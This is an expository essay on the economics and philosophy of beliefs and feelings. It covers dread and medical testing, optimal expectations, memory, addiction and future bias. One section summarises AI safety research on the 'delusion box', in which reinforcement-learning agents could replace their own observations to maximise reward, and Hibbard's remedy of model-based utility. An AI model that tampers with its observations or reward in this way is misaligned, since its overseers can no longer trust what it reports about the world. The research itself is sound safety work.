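The example of the patient whose dread lowers her utility by 0.4 × p², where p is the risk of illness she believes she faces, shows how much this can matter. Suppose her illness is now treatable, and treatment raises the utility of being ill from 0 to x. She is treated only if she tests positive, and treatment doesn't change her dread.

At a risk of 0.3, her expected utility without the test is still 0.664. With it, her expected utility is

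0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (x − 0.4) = 0.58 + 0.3x.

For the patient who feels dread, the test is worth taking only if 0.3x is at least 0.084, so x must be at least 0.28. A patient without dread would take the free test for any positive x. If x is 0.2, the treatment adds 0.06 to the first patient's expected utility, but the test raises her expected loss from dread by 0.084, from 0.036 to 0.12. She is therefore right, by her own standards, to refuse the test even though it could get her useful treatment.

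The threshold of 0.28 depends heavily on the assumption that treatment does not reduce dread. If treatment halved the dread of a patient who knows she is ill, from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold would fall to 0.08. The threshold also depends on how likely she already thinks the illness is. Without that reduction in dread, the threshold at a risk of p is 0.4 × (1 − p), which is only 0.04 when p is 0.9. Someone who is almost sure she is ill already suffers most of the dread, so a positive result adds little.

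### Testing for Huntington disease

People at risk of Huntington disease face this kind of choice. The disease is an incurable hereditary disorder of the nervous system that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. Someone with an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the gene, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show whether they do. The laboratory fee is $200 to $300, and the result could help people plan their work, savings and families.

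Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined. Over ten years, about 7 per cent took it, and about 5 per cent did so before showing any signs of the disease. People who join a study untested might be unusually reluctant to take the test, but testing rates in the wider population at risk are similar.

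Clinicians examined the participants about every nine months but did not share their findings with them. Participants with clearer signs of disease were more likely to take the test before the next visit. Growing older without symptoms lowers a person's risk below 50 per cent, but it did not make participants more likely to take the test.

The model patient can produce this pattern. She refuses the test when her risk is low and accepts it when her risk is high, provided a positive result has some use. But she also knows her risk and acts on it, and most participants apparently did neither. As the signs of disease grew and the actual chance of carrying the gene approached 100 per cent, participants' average estimate rose only from about 40 per cent to just over 50. Among untested people whom clinicians considered certain to have the disease, the average estimate was 52 per cent, and 11 per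 cent of these people reported no chance at all.

Their decisions were skewed in the same direction. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't, and more likely to make major financial changes. Untested people generally behaved like those who knew they didn't carry it. Even untested people with a risk above 90 per cent did not differ significantly from that group in pregnancy, divorce, finances or recreation, though some evidence suggested they retired more often.

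Huntington disease also affects the mind, and some people may not notice their own symptoms, the subject of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. Oster and colleagues adjusted their estimates of actual risk for symptoms that people tend to miss. They also found little updating among participants with few motor signs, whose thinking was probably not badly impaired. Unawareness may still account for part of the gap, but it doesn't explain well why some people reported no chance at all, since having an affected parent puts a person at risk even without noticeable symptoms.

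### What a Bayesian's feelings cannot explain

Dread alone doesn't make a Bayesian agent optimistic. *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2004) shows that it also fails to explain some attitudes to information that look like obvious results of hope and fear. The agent in the paper always updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the information source with the highest expected utility, where utility can be any continuous function of the belief the agent ends up with.

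Such an agent can avoid information. In one study that Eliaz and Spiegler cite, 46 per cent of people who had given blood for genetic testing refused to hear whether they were susceptible to breast cancer. A suitable utility function can account for a refusal at any given level of risk. The difficulties arise when a person's attitude to information varies with what they already believe.

If a patient wants the most accurate test available when she is nearly sure she is healthy, she cannot prefer the least accurate one when she is nearly sure she is ill. Suppose her risk is 1 per cent, and one possible test would clear her completely 59 times in 60 and otherwise raise her risk to 60 per cent. If she prefers a conclusive test to this one, she must value a belief of 60 per cent no more than a conclusive test taken from that belief. The same argument works for every other intermediate belief,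 since some partial test could lead to it from a very low risk. She must therefore find a conclusive test at least as good as any other at every level of risk.

Eliaz and Spiegler's result rules out only an agent who, near certainty, ranks complete information above or below every alternative and then reverses that ranking elsewhere. Other changes of attitude are still possible. For example, if treatment is worth 0.1 to the patient with squared dread, she refuses the conclusive test when her risk is 0.3 and accepts it when her risk is 0.9. But at 0.9 she would prefer a partial test to the conclusive one, if the partial test either proves she is ill or lowers her risk to 0.3.

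Their second example is a newspaper reader who thinks the left is probably right. Her first choice is a paper that leaves out some news favouring the right, followed by an objective paper, then one that leaves out some news favouring the left. Suppose a biased paper may suppress up to one unwelcome report in ten.

If the reader is 60 per cent confident in the left, the left-leaning paper will either prove her wrong or raise her confidence to at least 94 per cent. She prefers it to the objective paper however slight its bias, so staying at a confidence between 94 per cent and certainty must be worth more to her than going on to learn the truth. But if she is already 99.5 per cent confident, unwelcome news in the right-leaning paper lowers her confidence only to about 95 per cent, which is still in that range. She should then prefer the right-leaning paper to the objective one too, which contradicts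 her stated preference.

Two people with opposite wishes can also make identical choices. One patient's belief that she is ill with probability p is worth −0.4 × p² to her, so she fears illness. The same belief is worth p − 0.4 × p² to another patient, so she is happier the more likely illness seems. They will always choose the same tests, because the two values differ only by p, and the average value of p after any test equals its value before. Choices between sources of information therefore cannot reveal which belief a Bayesian agent would like to hold.

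Eliaz and Spiegler consider three ways to change the model: giving up expected utility, letting the prior belief affect utility (as some of Dillenberger and Raymond's models do), or giving up Bayesian updating. They favour the last, and the estimates made by people at risk of Huntington disease also support it.

### Choosing what to believe

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, model an agent whose beliefs are themselves the best ones to have. Its actions maximise expected utility according to those beliefs. The beliefs maximise its average well-being over time, which includes both the pleasure of looking forward and what actually happens. In the simplest case, where u(c) is the utility of what it eventually consumes, average well-being is proportional to

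½ Ê[u(c)] + ½ E[u(c)],

where Ê is the expectation under the agent's chosen beliefs and E the expectation under the true probabilities.

Suppose an entrepreneur has a 0.5 chance of success and chooses an effort level e. Success adds 2e to her utility, and the effort lowers it by e² whether or not she succeeds, so the effort that seems best to her equals the probability she assigns to success.

| Believed chance and effort | Utility she looks forward to | Actual expected utility | Average |
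|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

A little optimism raises anticipation by 0.11 and lowers the actual result by only 0.01. Brunnermeier and Parker find that this is typical, because a small departure from the best action lowers the result very little. Larger errors reduce it disproportionately more. In this example, if anticipation and the actual result count equally, the loss never outweighs the pleasure of anticipation, so the entrepreneur would do best to be certain of success. If anticipation counted only a quarter as much, she would do best to believe that her probability of success was 2/3.

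Brunnermeier and Parker's agent chooses its beliefs once and then updates them by Bayes' rule, so its optimism comes from its initial beliefs. Oster and colleagues adapt the idea to a person who can either take a conclusive test for the disease or remain free to choose a belief. In their account, the person may just ignore signs of the disease, without literally deciding what to believe.

In their model, a person who has made the right plans has a utility of 1 if healthy and 0 if ill. Suppose the wrong plans lower utility by 0.5 in either case, and the risk of illness is 50 per cent. An untested person who believes she is healthy anticipates a utility of 1 and plans accordingly, but her actual expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. A tested person makes the right plans, so the utility she anticipates and the utility she gets both average 0.5.

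| Weight on anticipation | Untested | Tested | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 | 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 | −0.05 |

At the higher weight, she would refuse even a free test. At the lower weight, she would take a free test, and its value rises to 0.18 at a risk of 60 per cent because her optimistic plans are then more likely to be wrong. A modest cost could therefore deter her at a risk of 50 per cent but not at 60. The model thus accounts for the low rate of testing, its rise with risk, and the optimistic estimates and plans.

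The person in this model refuses the test for a different reason than the patient with squared dread does. Her anticipation is linear in her belief, so she would gladly take the free test if she always updated by Bayes' rule. But she can choose her beliefs, and she refuses the test because the result would stop her from believing that she is healthy.

Brunnermeier and Parker's agent limits its optimism only because false beliefs lead to bad decisions. An agent with no decision to make would therefore be as optimistic as possible, and an agent might even want fewer options so that it could be more optimistic without choosing badly. Gollier and Muermann (2009), in *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment*, add a reason to limit optimism that doesn't depend on decisions, which is that higher expectations can lead to greater disappointment. A runner who spends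 three months expecting a good race enjoys the training more but risks being more disappointed by the result.

Their agent chooses an anticipated payoff y to maximise

k × u(y, y) + Σ p(c) × u(c, y),

where k is the weight on anticipation, p(c) is the true probability of getting c, and u(c, y) is the utility of getting c after expecting y. Suppose that the payoff lies between 0 and 1, and that u(c, y) = c − y²/2. The best expectation is then k/(1 + k), which is 0.2 if k is 0.25 and 0.5 if k is 1. In general, an agent with no interest in anticipation should expect the worst, and one that cares about nothing else should expect the best.

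If k stands for the length of the wait, Gollier and Muermann's model implies that people lower their hopes as the result approaches. They cite several experiments in which people did so. Their agent also takes fewer financial risks than an ordinary expected utility maximiser, whereas Brunnermeier and Parker's agent takes more. Gollier and Muermann count this lower risk-taking in their model's favour, since many households own no shares.

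Changing one's mind may also have a cost of its own. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, suggest that people resist evidence partly because revising a belief takes effort and can damage their standing with others. Their agent chooses the belief q that maximises

U(q, o) − λ × D(q, p),

where o is what it observes, p is its previous belief, D measures how far q is from p, and λ is the cost of moving. U can combine how pleasant the belief is with how well it explains the observation. If no belief is more pleasant than another and the other terms have equal weight, the best q is the one given by Bayes' rule.

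Hyland and Albarracin simulate an agent that begins with a belief of 0.3 in something it would like to be true. Suppose the pleasantness of its belief equals the probability it assigns, and it then sees evidence that favours neither side. Its belief rises to 0.54 if λ is 1, but only to 0.32 if λ is 10. If λ is 1 and the agent has the opposite wish, its belief would fall to 0.14, so two agents can start from the same belief, see the same evidence and reach very different beliefs.

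The simulations reproduce this kind of polarisation and a preference for agreeable evidence, but Hyland and Albarracin do not test the model on people. The Huntington estimates barely changed with symptoms, which would fit a high penalty for changing one's mind. But that penalty alone would keep estimates near the initial 50 per cent, and could not lower the estimate of anyone with clear symptoms to zero.

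### Wanting things to be so

When these agents deceive themselves, they get something they want, a comforting belief. Philosophers have objected that this is usually not what people want. A patient wants to be healthy, and a parent wants her child to be safe. Neither would accept a firm but false belief instead, even if they would never discover the mistake.

Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of the objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. They could choose a life of friendship or literary success, and once inside they would not know it wasn't real. Nozick thought most people would refuse because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If so, experience cannot be the only thing with utility.

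In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested whether people refuse to enter an experience machine because they care about reality or because they prefer the life they already have. He asked participants to imagine learning that they were already living in such a machine and could leave. If they cared above all about reality, most should have chosen to leave. Only about half did when he told them little about the life outside, and most chose to stay when he told them they were really prisoners.

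Dan Weijers later found that more than four in five people rejected Nozick's original offer. When he asked them to choose for a stranger, and reduced the influence of attachment to the existing life, slightly more than half favoured the machine. These replies make people's refusals weaker evidence that reality is valuable, since a good part of the refusal seems to come from attachment to the familiar. But they don't establish that only experience matters, since many of De Brigard's participants were prepared to leave a life they knew for a real one they knew almost nothing about.

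An agent can care about both the facts and its beliefs, as the patient does. Suppose no treatment is available and someone offers her a pill that will make her certain she is well. The pill removes a loss of 0.036 from dread and doesn't affect her health, so u(s, K, a) is higher if she takes it. Caring about her health limits what she will give up for comfort, but gives her no reason to refuse comfort that doesn't harm it.

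She will refuse the pill only if she also values being right. If being certain of something false lowered her utility by 0.2, her expected loss from taking the pill would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is more than its benefit. This loss depends on how K compares with s, so a utility function with separate terms for her health and her feelings cannot include it.

### Agents that alter their own observations

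Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied a similar problem for agents whose utility depends on what they observe. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", which an agent can program to replace its observations with any others it chooses. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) sets out their argument and proposes a remedy. Hibbard compares the box to the wires in a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains.

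Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward as part of each observation and tries to collect as much as it can. A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a history of observations that counts as success, and a prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly. They argue that these three will use the box, though Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs.

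Let P be the first agent's probability that the box exists, and suppose the agent can get an average reward of 0.8 without the box and 1 with it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). The agent therefore prefers to try the box once P is above about 0.83, and exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. The knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently choose the box, because its utility is higher for histories it considered improbable, and observations it programmed itself can hardly surprise it.

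Hibbard's remedy is to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. The agent first finds the program that best explains its whole history of actions and observations. It then works out how likely each sequence of hidden states z is under that program, q, and averages the utilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where h is the history. He compares this to his own concern for his dogs, which are out of sight. He judges that they are happy from what he believes about them, and he would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

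Suppose an agent should keep a lamp lit in another room, and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is lit. It can program the box to always show a lit lamp. If its utility depends on the picture, using the box raises its expected utility to the maximum of 1. But the box leaves expected utility at 0.6 for an agent whose utility depends on the lamp, because that agent knows the picture would look the same if the lamp were out. It can do better by going to switch the lamp on. Its beliefs serve only as weights in the average, as they do for an agent with ordinary utility u(s, a).

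The remedy depends on the agent having a good model. An agent that had not learned how the box works might mistake the picture for the lamp. The designer also has to specify the lamp before the agent has built a model that contains one, for example by supplying descriptions or images for the agent to match to part of its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or must keep searching. Hibbard therefore expects the method to work only in environments that designers know something about, such as the physical world. He supports the method with two worked examples instead of a general proof.

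Hibbard proves that, under some usual assumptions, an agent of this kind will not choose to escape the remedy by rewriting its own utility function to reward something easier, even if it could. It judges the change by the utility function it has now, just as a woman who cared only about what she values now would refuse a drug that made her love counting grass.

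## How should past experience count?

The patient who turns down a test is protecting how she will feel in the months ahead. She cannot change what she has already felt. This suggests that an agent can ignore its past experience when it chooses, which is true in the simplest model.

### When the past cancels out

Suppose an agent's lifetime utility is the sum of what it has experienced so far, P, and what it will experience from now on. If F(a) is the future utility it expects after act a, the act is worth

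P + F(a).

P is the same for every act, so the agent prefers a to b exactly when F(a) is larger than F(b). Suppose one person's life so far has been worth 50 and another's −50. If each can choose between a holiday worth 6 and one worth 4, both should choose the one worth 6. Someone who has lost their memory and can only guess at P should make the same choice, because their guess is the same whichever holiday they take.

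Adding past utility to the total does not change an agent's choice, because it adds the same amount to every option. *A computational model of affects* (Turkia, 2008) describes a simulated agent that maximises the utility it expects over the rest of its life. According to Turkia, an agent that maximised lifetime utility instead would die once its expected future utility fell below zero. But both agents would make the same choice. If the past was worth 50, the future would be worth −5 and death would bring no further utility, the agent that counts only the future compares −5 with 0, and the agent that counts its whole life compares 45 with 50. Dying is better by 5 in both cases.

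The argument assumes that total utility is the sum of past and future utility, which may not be true if utility is bounded, and that past experience does not change what later experience is worth. It leaves open how far an agent should respect a past self's wishes about the future, because the agent can still fulfil them.

### Habits and addictions

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, model a person whose enjoyment of a good depends on how much of it they have already consumed. Utility at time t is

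U(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)],

where c is consumption of the good, such as cigarettes, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that sums up past consumption of the good. Smoking adds to the stock and its effects wear off at a rate δ, so in the simplest version the stock changes at the rate c − δS.

This formula counts earlier cigarettes only through their effect on the value of smoking now, and leaves out the pleasure they gave. A larger stock makes the same number of cigarettes less satisfying, which is called *tolerance*, but it can also make an additional cigarette more attractive.

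Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would lead them to consume more later. When utility and earnings are quadratic, the condition for this is

(σ + 2δ) × A > B,

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, A is how much an extra unit of stock adds to the appeal of consuming more, and B is how much worse each extra unit of stock is than the one before. Suppose A is 1, B is 0.5 and σ is 0.1. If δ is 0.3, the left side is 0.7, and someone who smoked more in the past will smoke more now. If δ is 0.1, the left side is only 0.3, and a heavier past leads the same person to cut down, because the damage lasts longer. If δ is 0.2, the two sides are equal. Past smoking then has no effect on present smoking, although it still affects how the smoker feels.

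With more complicated utility functions, there can be a threshold of past consumption below which consumption falls towards zero and above which it rises to a high and stable level. Two people with the same utility function can therefore end up as an abstainer and a heavy smoker because their histories differ. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little, and why a stressful period such as unemployment can start an addiction that outlasts it.

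They claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning only that the person follows a consistent plan. Someone can meet this definition while discounting the future so heavily that the harm hardly counts. The model therefore shows that an agent with a single, stable utility function can have a habit, but it doesn't show whether the habit is good for the agent.

### Pleasure from memory

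People also enjoy remembering things, as Jon Elster and George Loewenstein emphasised in a 1992 essay on memory and anticipation. Tversky and Griffin, in *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*, separate two effects of a memory. The memory itself makes people happy or unhappy (the *endowment effect*), and it sets a standard for judging later events (the *contrast effect*).

Only the contrast effect can change a choice. Suppose someone is choosing between a trip to a modest hotel, worth 5, and a week at home, worth 4. If they stayed in a grand hotel last year, fond memories add 3 to both options, but the modest hotel now seems shabby, which takes 2 off the trip. The trip is then worth 6 and the week at home 7, so staying home becomes the better choice.

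| | Modest trip | Week at home |
|---|---|---|
| No grand hotel | 5 | 4 |
| Memories only | 8 | 7 |
| Memories and contrast | 6 | 7 |

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2016), in *Memorable Consumption*, build both effects into a model of spending. In each period, a consumer buys an amount x of ordinary goods and an amount m of a memorable good, such as holidays, and gets

u(x, m) + v(m, Λ) + Υ.

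Λ is the amount of the memorable good that the consumer is used to, and v is the extra utility from consuming something out of the ordinary. v is zero unless m exceeds Λ by enough, so a meal at a restaurant one visits every week creates no lasting memory. Υ is the utility from earlier memories. In the next period, Υ becomes ν × (Υ + v), where ν is a number below 1 that measures how well memories last, and Λ moves gradually towards the amount the consumer has recently bought.

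Gilboa and colleagues point out that Υ affects how well off the consumer is but not the best plan from now on. Υ is a constant, like P. The customary level Λ does affect the plan, because a consumer who is used to luxury has to spend more to create a new memory.

Before the event, however, the consumer should count the memories it will create, because they are part of the future. If β is the factor by which the consumer discounts each period, a memorable event with an extra utility of v is worth v/(1 − βν) in total. With β at 0.95 and ν at 0.9, that is about 6.9 times its value in the first period. Gilboa and colleagues use this to explain why some couples spend a quarter of their annual income on a wedding. Under the standard theory, they should spread their spending evenly, and under a theory with only a contrast effect, they should avoid a honeymoon that makes the rest of married life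 look drab. Couples who marry earlier in life also have longer to enjoy the memory.

The effect may be large enough to matter for economic policy. Hai, Krueger and Postlewaite estimate that swings in household consumption caused by income shocks reduce welfare by 20.4 percentage points if memorable goods are ignored, and by 12.3 if they are included. The second figure is lower because a household that spends heavily one year and little the next may still be enjoying what it bought.

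### Remembered and lived experience

These models assume that people remember good events as good, and to a reasonable degree. Experiments on pain suggest that memory follows other rules.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors had 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they kept the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then left it in for 30 more while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and half a minute more.

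The colonoscopy patients who had the longer examination showed the same pattern. They rated its final moments at 1.7 on a ten-point scale of pain, compared with 2.5 for the others, and the unpleasantness of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end (the *peak-end rule*) and give little weight to how long it lasted (*duration neglect*).

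An agent can follow the peak-end rule and neglect duration without being inconsistent. *Time for Memorable Consumption* (Minardi and Savochkin, 2023) gives axioms for an agent that adds the utility of recollecting the past to the utility of current consumption, and its model allows for both behaviors. If a longer episode leaves a better memory, such an agent may reasonably choose it.

But the better memory has to outweigh the added discomfort. Suppose the extra half minute in cold water adds 3 units of discomfort, and each later recollection of the longer trial is less unpleasant by 0.1. The longer trial is then the better choice only for someone who will recall it more than 30 times, and few people would recall such a trial that often. If feelings are all that matter, lived experience should guide the choice, including the feelings that come from remembering. If only memory counted, the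 daily shock to the patient with two toasters would not matter at all.

The strongest reason to give memory more weight than this is that it influences what people do next. In the colonoscopy trial, patients who had the longer examination were slightly more likely to return for another one years later. Colonoscopies can detect cancer early, so the extra minute of mild discomfort may be worthwhile for the patient, even though she returns because of a misleading memory.

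People may also care about the order of events. Gilboa and colleagues note that people often prefer consumption that rises from 10 to 12 to 14 over the reverse. Someone who values improvement for its own sake could reasonably want the mildest part of an examination to come last. That preference less clearly justifies adding avoidable pain.

### Hoping that the pain is over

So far, past experience has mattered through its effects. People also seem to have preferences about the past itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes up in hospital and cannot remember the previous day. Either he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. Parfit expected that most people in the patient's place would hope they had had the ten-hour operation, because it would be over.

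*Future bias* is the preference for pains to be past rather than future and for pleasures to be future rather than past. It is *absolute* if a person would prefer any amount of past pain to the slightest future pain. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, gives an everyday example of the bias towards future pleasure. After watching a film he has waited years to see, he feels a little sad and envies friends who have yet to see it.

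Dread explains part of the patient's hope. If the operation is still to come, he will spend today afraid of it, which he has good reason to want to avoid. But if he gave past and future pain equal weight, a day of dread would have to be as bad as nine hours of surgery before he hoped for the longer operation. Anyone who thinks the hope reasonable without such extreme dread must give past pain less weight because it is past.

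Philosophers long took it as self-evident that people have this preference. *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (2020) tested it on adults and children. From the age of seven, participants generally preferred pain to be in the past and pleasure in the future when the amounts were equal. But most dropped the preference as soon as the past held more pain or pleasure than the future, contrary to Parfit's prediction. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* compares these results with a study by Preston Greene and colleagues. Both studies found that the bias is not absolute, though they differ on its strength. This counts against the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's claim that people give past pains and pleasures no weight.

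These surveys concern hypothetical cases, and few people have had to hope for one operation or the other. They also measure what people prefer, not what people consider rational. According to Podgorski, psychologists had not studied, as of 2025, whether people consider the bias rational.

### Is the difference arbitrary?

Most philosophers think it irrational to care less about a pain just because it is further in the future, but don't object to caring less about a pain because it is past. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Greene and Sullivan argue that anyone who rejects the bias towards the near future should also reject future bias and be neutral between all times.

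Sullivan later argued for this on the grounds that a rational agent's preferences should ignore arbitrary differences between options, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer either one. Podgorski gives the example of a man who hates pain on Mondays. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, and is relieved to learn that a forgotten childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. Yet pain feels the same to him on any day. If his preference is irrational because the day makes no difference to the pain, perhaps the patient's is too, since an hour of surgery hurts just as much whether it happened yesterday or will happen tomorrow.

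A moderate Humean, who objects only to preferences that conflict, can reply that the man who hates Mondays does not contradict himself. This reply defends future bias, but it also defends his attitude to Mondays, which many people will find unacceptable. To defend future bias and still condemn his attitude, we need a reason why the difference between past and future matters.

Another argument against future bias appeals to self-interest. The patient hopes that his life contains ten hours of pain instead of one, so he hopes for a worse life. But this assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove, because a defender of future bias denies that a rational person must always want the life that is better when judged from no particular time.

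Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, avoids this difficulty by comparing experiences with other goods. He argues that a rational person's rate of exchange between an experience and another kind of good must be the same whether the experience is past or future. Suppose a writer would accept three hours of pain to save a manuscript. If those hours are behind her, a strong future bias implies that she should now be willing to have suffered far more for it, although neither the manuscript nor the pain has changed. Someone who accepts future bias will reply that this shift in the exchange rate is exactly what the bias consists in, so the case clarifies the disagreement but does less to settle it.

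### A certain loss

An earlier paper, *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011), describes a case in which future bias affects what a person does, if the person is also averse to risk. A preference about the past might otherwise seem harmless because nobody can act on it. The patient, for example, can't arrange to have had the longer operation.

On Monday, a patient learns that she will have one of two courses of surgery, with equal probability. The early course is a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a one-hour operation on Thursday. The late course is a three-hour operation on Thursday. All the operations are equally painful, and each causes amnesia for several days. When she wakes up on Wednesday, she won't know which course she is on.

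She dislikes risk, and will accept a little more pain on average to bring the good and bad outcomes closer together. On Monday, the hospital offers her a pill called Help Early, which shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late course. On Wednesday, the hospital offers her Help Late, which lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes on the late course. The table shows what she counts each day.

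| | Early course | Late course | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, no pill | 300 | 180 | 240 | 120 |
| Monday, with Help Early | 271 | 211 | 241 | 60 |
| Wednesday, after Help Early | 31 | 211 | 121 | 180 |
| Wednesday, after both pills | 61 | 181 | 121 | 120 |

On Monday, all the pain is in the future, and the early course is worse. Help Early halves the gap between the courses but adds one minute of pain on average, so she takes it. By Wednesday, the four hours on Tuesday no longer count for her, and the late course is worse. Help Late narrows that gap without adding any pain on average, so she takes it too. Her total pain is then 301 minutes on the early course or 181 on the late one, in either case one minute more than if she had refused both pills.

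She can foresee this and still be unable to avoid it. If she refuses Help Early, she will want Help Late on Wednesday, because it narrows the gap in her remaining pain from 120 minutes to 60. If she expects to take Help Late, she has even more reason to take Help Early on Monday. She prefers taking each pill to refusing it, whatever she does about the other. Her Monday and Wednesday selves are like two people who would both be better off if they cooperated, but each do better by not cooperating.

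A patient with the same dislike of risk but no future bias would refuse Help Late. On Wednesday, she would still count Tuesday's pain, so after Help Early her possible totals would be 271 and 211 minutes, and Help Late would widen the gap from 60 minutes to 120. This difference between the two patients depends on risk aversion. If a patient cared only about the average amount of pain, past pain would cancel out when she compared her options, and she would act the same way with or without future bias.

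### Who is to blame for the loss?

Dougherty does not claim to have shown that future bias is irrational. One could instead blame the patient's attitude to risk, say that each attitude is acceptable alone but the combination is not, or deny that a sure loss of this kind shows any irrationality.

People who take the last view can point out that the patient would avoid the loss if she could commit herself on Monday to refusing Wednesday's pill. Her problem would then be a lack of self-control rather than a fault in her preferences. Dougherty replies that the same argument would excuse Maurice, the traveller with circular preferences, who would pay to swap one trip for another until he was back where he started. Maurice could also avoid his loss by committing himself in advance, but few philosophers conclude that nothing is wrong with his preferences.

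Blaming the combination alone looks arbitrary unless someone can explain what is wrong with it. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* nevertheless argues, partly from data on how people combine the two attitudes, that a faulty combination doesn't show that either attitude is faulty. It adds that if one of them is irrational, the data give no reason to think future bias is the irrational one.

Risk aversion could plausibly be to blame. The patient must be willing to give up something for every reduction in risk, however small, which is more than most people mean by caution. Greene and Sullivan, who share Dougherty's suspicion of future bias, think it irrational to be risk-averse about pain at all. Under expected utility, someone who prefers one hour of pain for certain to an even chance of two hours or none must treat two hours as more than twice as bad as one. Podgorski objects that the utilities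 in such a calculation may just summarise the person's choices, so they can reflect a dislike of gambling rather than a view about how bad two hours of pain would be.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney devised a case that relies on time travel instead of risk aversion. In Podgorski's version, a demon has given Tim so many electric shocks that he has lost count. Tim can now take one more shock or refuse it. If he takes it, the demon will send instructions back in time to give him 10,000 shocks, and if he refuses, 10,005. Tim's past suffering depends on his choice, so it doesn't cancel out when he compares the options. If he cares only about future pain, he will refuse the shock.

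Tarsney finds the refusal reasonable, but Podgorski adds an earlier offer that makes it leave Tim worse off. On the first day, the demon offers to make the next three shocks painless if Tim will take two extra ones after his final decision. Tim accepts because all five are still in the future. He ends up with 10,004 painful shocks, but would have had 10,001 if he had turned down the early offer and taken the single shock at the end. A similar case without time travel is possible only if an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the past, as Jeffrey's agent does with the two boxes, so a causal decision theorist who distrusts examples involving time travel can dismiss this one.

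### Regretting dinner

Greene and Sullivan try to show that future bias can lead to a foolish decision on a single occasion. Jack has won a free dinner at a fine restaurant for any night this week. He goes on Monday and enjoys it. On Tuesday he wishes the dinner were still to come, and so regrets not choosing a later date. The same would happen after any night but the last. If it is reasonable for him to avoid options he knows he will regret, he should book the last possible table, even if the food will be worse by then.

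Podgorski answers that Jack would also regret choosing the worse dinner, and would regret it sooner, because when he books, both dinners are still in the future and he would be giving up the better one. If all the dinners are equally good, booking the last night avoids this problem, but it no longer seems foolish, since a person who likes having something to look forward to might do it anyway.

The principle about regret is also too strong. Podgorski borrows a case from Richard Pettigrew in which a diner chooses between two menus. The first begins with a pill that will make him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The second begins with a pill that will make him hate both, though the ice cream slightly less, and ends with the ice cream. He will regret choosing the first menu, because he will wish he were eating the ice cream, but he won't regret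 choosing the second, even though he will hate his dessert. A principle that recommends the second menu gives regret far too much weight.

A weaker principle would count only regrets that the person now regards as appropriate. The diner has no reason to respect a regret that a pill will cause. Jack's case is different. If he thinks it right to care less about past pleasures, he can hardly dismiss Tuesday's disappointment as a change of taste. This improves the argument, but it still doesn't show that saving the best dinner for Saturday is absurd.

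### Does time's passing justify the bias?

Defenders of future bias often say that a past pain is over, while a future one is getting closer. The philosopher Arthur Prior drew attention in 1959 to the relief we express by saying "Thank goodness that's over", and many others have since connected that relief with the view that time really passes. On the opposing, *static* view, the past and the future are just different directions in time, so caring more about either would be like caring more about what happens on one's left.

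Even if time passes, we still need to know why that should make future pain matter more than past pain. Podgorski goes through the main theories. According to *presentism*, only the present exists, so yesterday's operation and tomorrow's are equally unreal. According to the *growing block* theory, the past and present exist but the future does not, which if anything suggests caring more about the past. Saad draws that conclusion, and argues that anyone who gives the theory some credence has a reason to prefer good events to happen earlier. A *shrinking block* theory, in which the past stops existing and the future is already real, would support future bias, but almost nobody believes it.

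Suppose a patient can have a one-hour operation tomorrow, or travel back to the Middle Ages and have a two-hour operation there. The longer operation would be in the past, but she would be mad to choose it for that reason, because she would still have to go through it. She seems to care about what lies ahead in her own life, not in the history of the world.

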